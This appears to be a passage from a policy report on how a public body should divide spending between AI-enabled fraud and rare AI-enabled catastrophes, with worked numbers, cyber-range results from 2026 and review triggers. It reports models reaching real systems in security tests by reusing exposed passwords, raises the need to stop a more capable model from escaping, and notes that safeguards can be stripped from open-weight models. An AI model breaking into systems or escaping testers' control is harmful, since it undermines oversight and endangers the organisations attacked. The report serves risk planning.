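Incident reporting could pass or fail, depending on what people report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from news stories. According to Qiao and colleagues, it had about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. Some of that growth may come from heavier news coverage. Such a database could help investigators notice a new scam, but a failed attempt to make a pathogen will rarely reach the news. If incident reporting is 60% as good as dedicated work against fraud and 10% as good as dedicated work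 against attacks, the total is 0.7 and it fails.

A confidential system that also collects near misses has a better chance of passing. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords. Reports of those incidents could help ordinary companies fix weaknesses that thieves also use, and help testers stop a more capable model from escaping. If near-miss reports raise the second fraction from 10% to 50%, the total becomes 1.1 and the system passes.

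Nobody has measured these fractions, so the numbers only illustrate the rule. But near-miss reporting does seem underdeveloped. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Model testing will often help more against one kind of harm than the other. It may be nearly as effective against biological attacks as work dedicated to preventing them, because the most capable models are the most likely to give an attacker new abilities. It may do much less against fraud, since scammers can manage with older models. If it were 90% as effective as dedicated work against biological attacks and 20% as effective against fraud, it would still pass.

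Technical staff pass this test less easily than they seem to. A specialist who spends half the week on fraud and half on attacks, and is fully effective at both, scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is no better than hiring two part-time specialists. Sharing a specialist is better only if some of the work helps with both harms at once, or if the body can move the person quickly when one threat grows.

The rule also changes when one dedicated programme gets no money. At a 0.2% chance of attack, the whole £100 million goes to fraud, where the last £1 million prevents £1.08 million of losses. The first £1 million spent on protection against attacks would prevent only £0.8 million, so a shared project's effect on attacks counts for about three-quarters as much as its effect on fraud. The project passes only if *f* + 0.74*a* is more than 1. If it passes, it may be the only project the body funds that protects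 against attacks.

The fractions will fall as a shared project grows, because a second reporting system adds little to the first. The model does not account for this, so taken literally it implies that the body should keep moving money into a good shared project until a dedicated programme has no money left. The body should re-estimate the fractions before each large increase in the project's funding.

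### Paying for information first

When the best split depends on an unknown probability, it can be worth paying to find out more before dividing the rest of the budget. Knowing the true probability would be worth £43 million, the average loss from planning for a 1.4% chance, because the body could then always choose the best split. But no study could reveal whether the true chance is 0.2% or 3%.

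*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for organisations choosing AI trials, treats the value of perfect information only as an upper limit on what a trial's findings could be worth. A specific trial is worth running for its information only if what it is likely to teach is worth more than the trial costs. A trial that can't change the decision has no value as information, though there may be other reasons to run it.

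Questions about effectiveness are easier to test. Suppose the chance of attack is 1%, and the body doesn't know whether each £1 million cuts attack losses by 1% or by 0.2%. It would spend about £28 million on reducing attack losses, and its expected loss would be £435 million. If it knew which rate was right, its expected loss would be £388 million at the 1% rate and £454 million at the 0.2% rate, an average of £421 million. Knowing the rate is therefore worth about £14 million.

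Suppose the body can run a drill that gives the right answer four times out of five. The body spends £38 million against attacks if the laboratory does well in the drill and £11 million if it does badly. The average expected loss falls to about £430 million, so the drill is worth roughly £5 million a year. Taking £1 million from the other programmes increases losses by about £1.9 million, so the body should pay at most a little over £2 million for the drill.

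As with the decision to publish a model, the body should run the drill before it does anything hard to reverse, such as committing £30 million to a new laboratory.

Tests of AI models also burden the companies that have to cooperate, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) gives a rule for limiting that burden. If two tests are equally informative about a risk, only the less burdensome one is necessary. It is hard to tell whether two tests are equally informative, because no single score captures everything a test can reveal.

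### How fast the cyber threat changed in 2026

The body should also expect good estimates to go out of date. Offensive cyber capability (the ability to break into computer systems) is the clearest recent example because official testers measured it several times in one year.

AISI, Britain's AI testing institute, tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

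AISI then built harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two new OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

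AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off and no security team watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results are therefore poor evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released version, but much better evidence of how quickly the underlying ability grew. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another evaluator, Irregular, also reports a large rise. Success on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, and success on easy ones rose from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

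The speed surprised even the testers, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Citing OpenAI's July document on GPT-5.6, Qiao and colleagues wrote in November that models could not yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target without help. The December result doesn't quite contradict them, because a network that nobody is watching isn't fully defended, but it makes their assessment much less reassuring.

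Real attacks changed over roughly the same period. In late September, Martin reported that software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, but nobody had yet observed a matching rise in attacks. On 3 November, NCSC officials warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but experts still had not seen a matching increase in the exploitation of those flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

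The November statements are based on slightly different measures, and the NCSC added that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses. Even so, officials were describing a change about two months after it began, so a body that waits for incident counts to rise will respond late.

All of this happened within one British budget year, which starts in April. A body that had classed AI-assisted break-ins as rare catastrophes that spring would have had to reclassify them as a common present harm by the autumn. The worst cyberattacks still belong in the rare category, although the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

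Safeguards may not delay the spread of these abilities for long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best model anyone can download scores about as well as the best closed models did 6–7 months earlier, on an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. If the lag stays the same, models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could be available for download by the summer of 2027, a few months into the next British budget year.

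### Review dates and triggers

A yearly budget round is too slow for a threat like this. Fixed reviews every three or six months would help, but officials under pressure can always explain why a new result doesn't justify moving money. The body can reduce that temptation by setting a trigger, which means deciding beforehand which event would change the split and by how much.

Suppose the body thinks there is a 20% chance that attackers can already get serious help from AI. It puts the yearly chance of a biological attack at 3% if they can and 0.5% if they can't. The weighted average is 1%, so it allocates £44 million to biological attacks. The body plans a test in which novices attempt a harmless but difficult laboratory procedure with a new model's help. It expects them to succeed 80% of the time if AI gives attackers serious help and 20% of the time if it doesn't.

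- If the novices succeed, the two possibilities become equally likely. The average chance of an attack rises to 1.75%, and attacks should get £62 million.
- If they fail, the probability that attackers can get serious help falls to about 6%. The average chance drops to 0.65%, and attacks should get £29 million.

After a success with half the year left, the body would move about £9 million from fraud to attacks. It can only do this if it hasn't committed all the money, so it may need a small reserve or contracts it can pause.

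A body that increases spending on catastrophes after every alarming test but never cuts it after a reassuring one will end up spending too much on them. Writing down in advance how it will respond to each result makes this less likely.

Qiao and colleagues suggest broader reasons to reassess a risk, including a large increase in use, a move into high-impact settings and a cluster of similar incidents. These are sensible but too vague to use as triggers until the body adds numbers. "A cluster of incidents" could become "three confirmed cases in 90 days in which an attacker used an AI model to enter a hospital network". The body should also name the person who decides whether the event has happened, and say whether a test with safeguards switched off counts.

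A test can stop being useful as a trigger. Once a model beats Zero Energy in every run, the range can't measure further progress, and a body that relied on it alone would miss later gains in capability. The body needs to pay for a harder test before models solve the current one, and to use more than one measure. Irregular's most difficult challenges, for example, could still show improvement.

A trigger may also require moving a threat to a different budget line. When AI-assisted break-ins become common enough to count, the body can compare what different measures achieve and drop the ones that fail, as it does with fraud. It would still need expert judgement to estimate the chance of an attack that shut down a national power grid, so that part of the threat should stay in the catastrophe budget.
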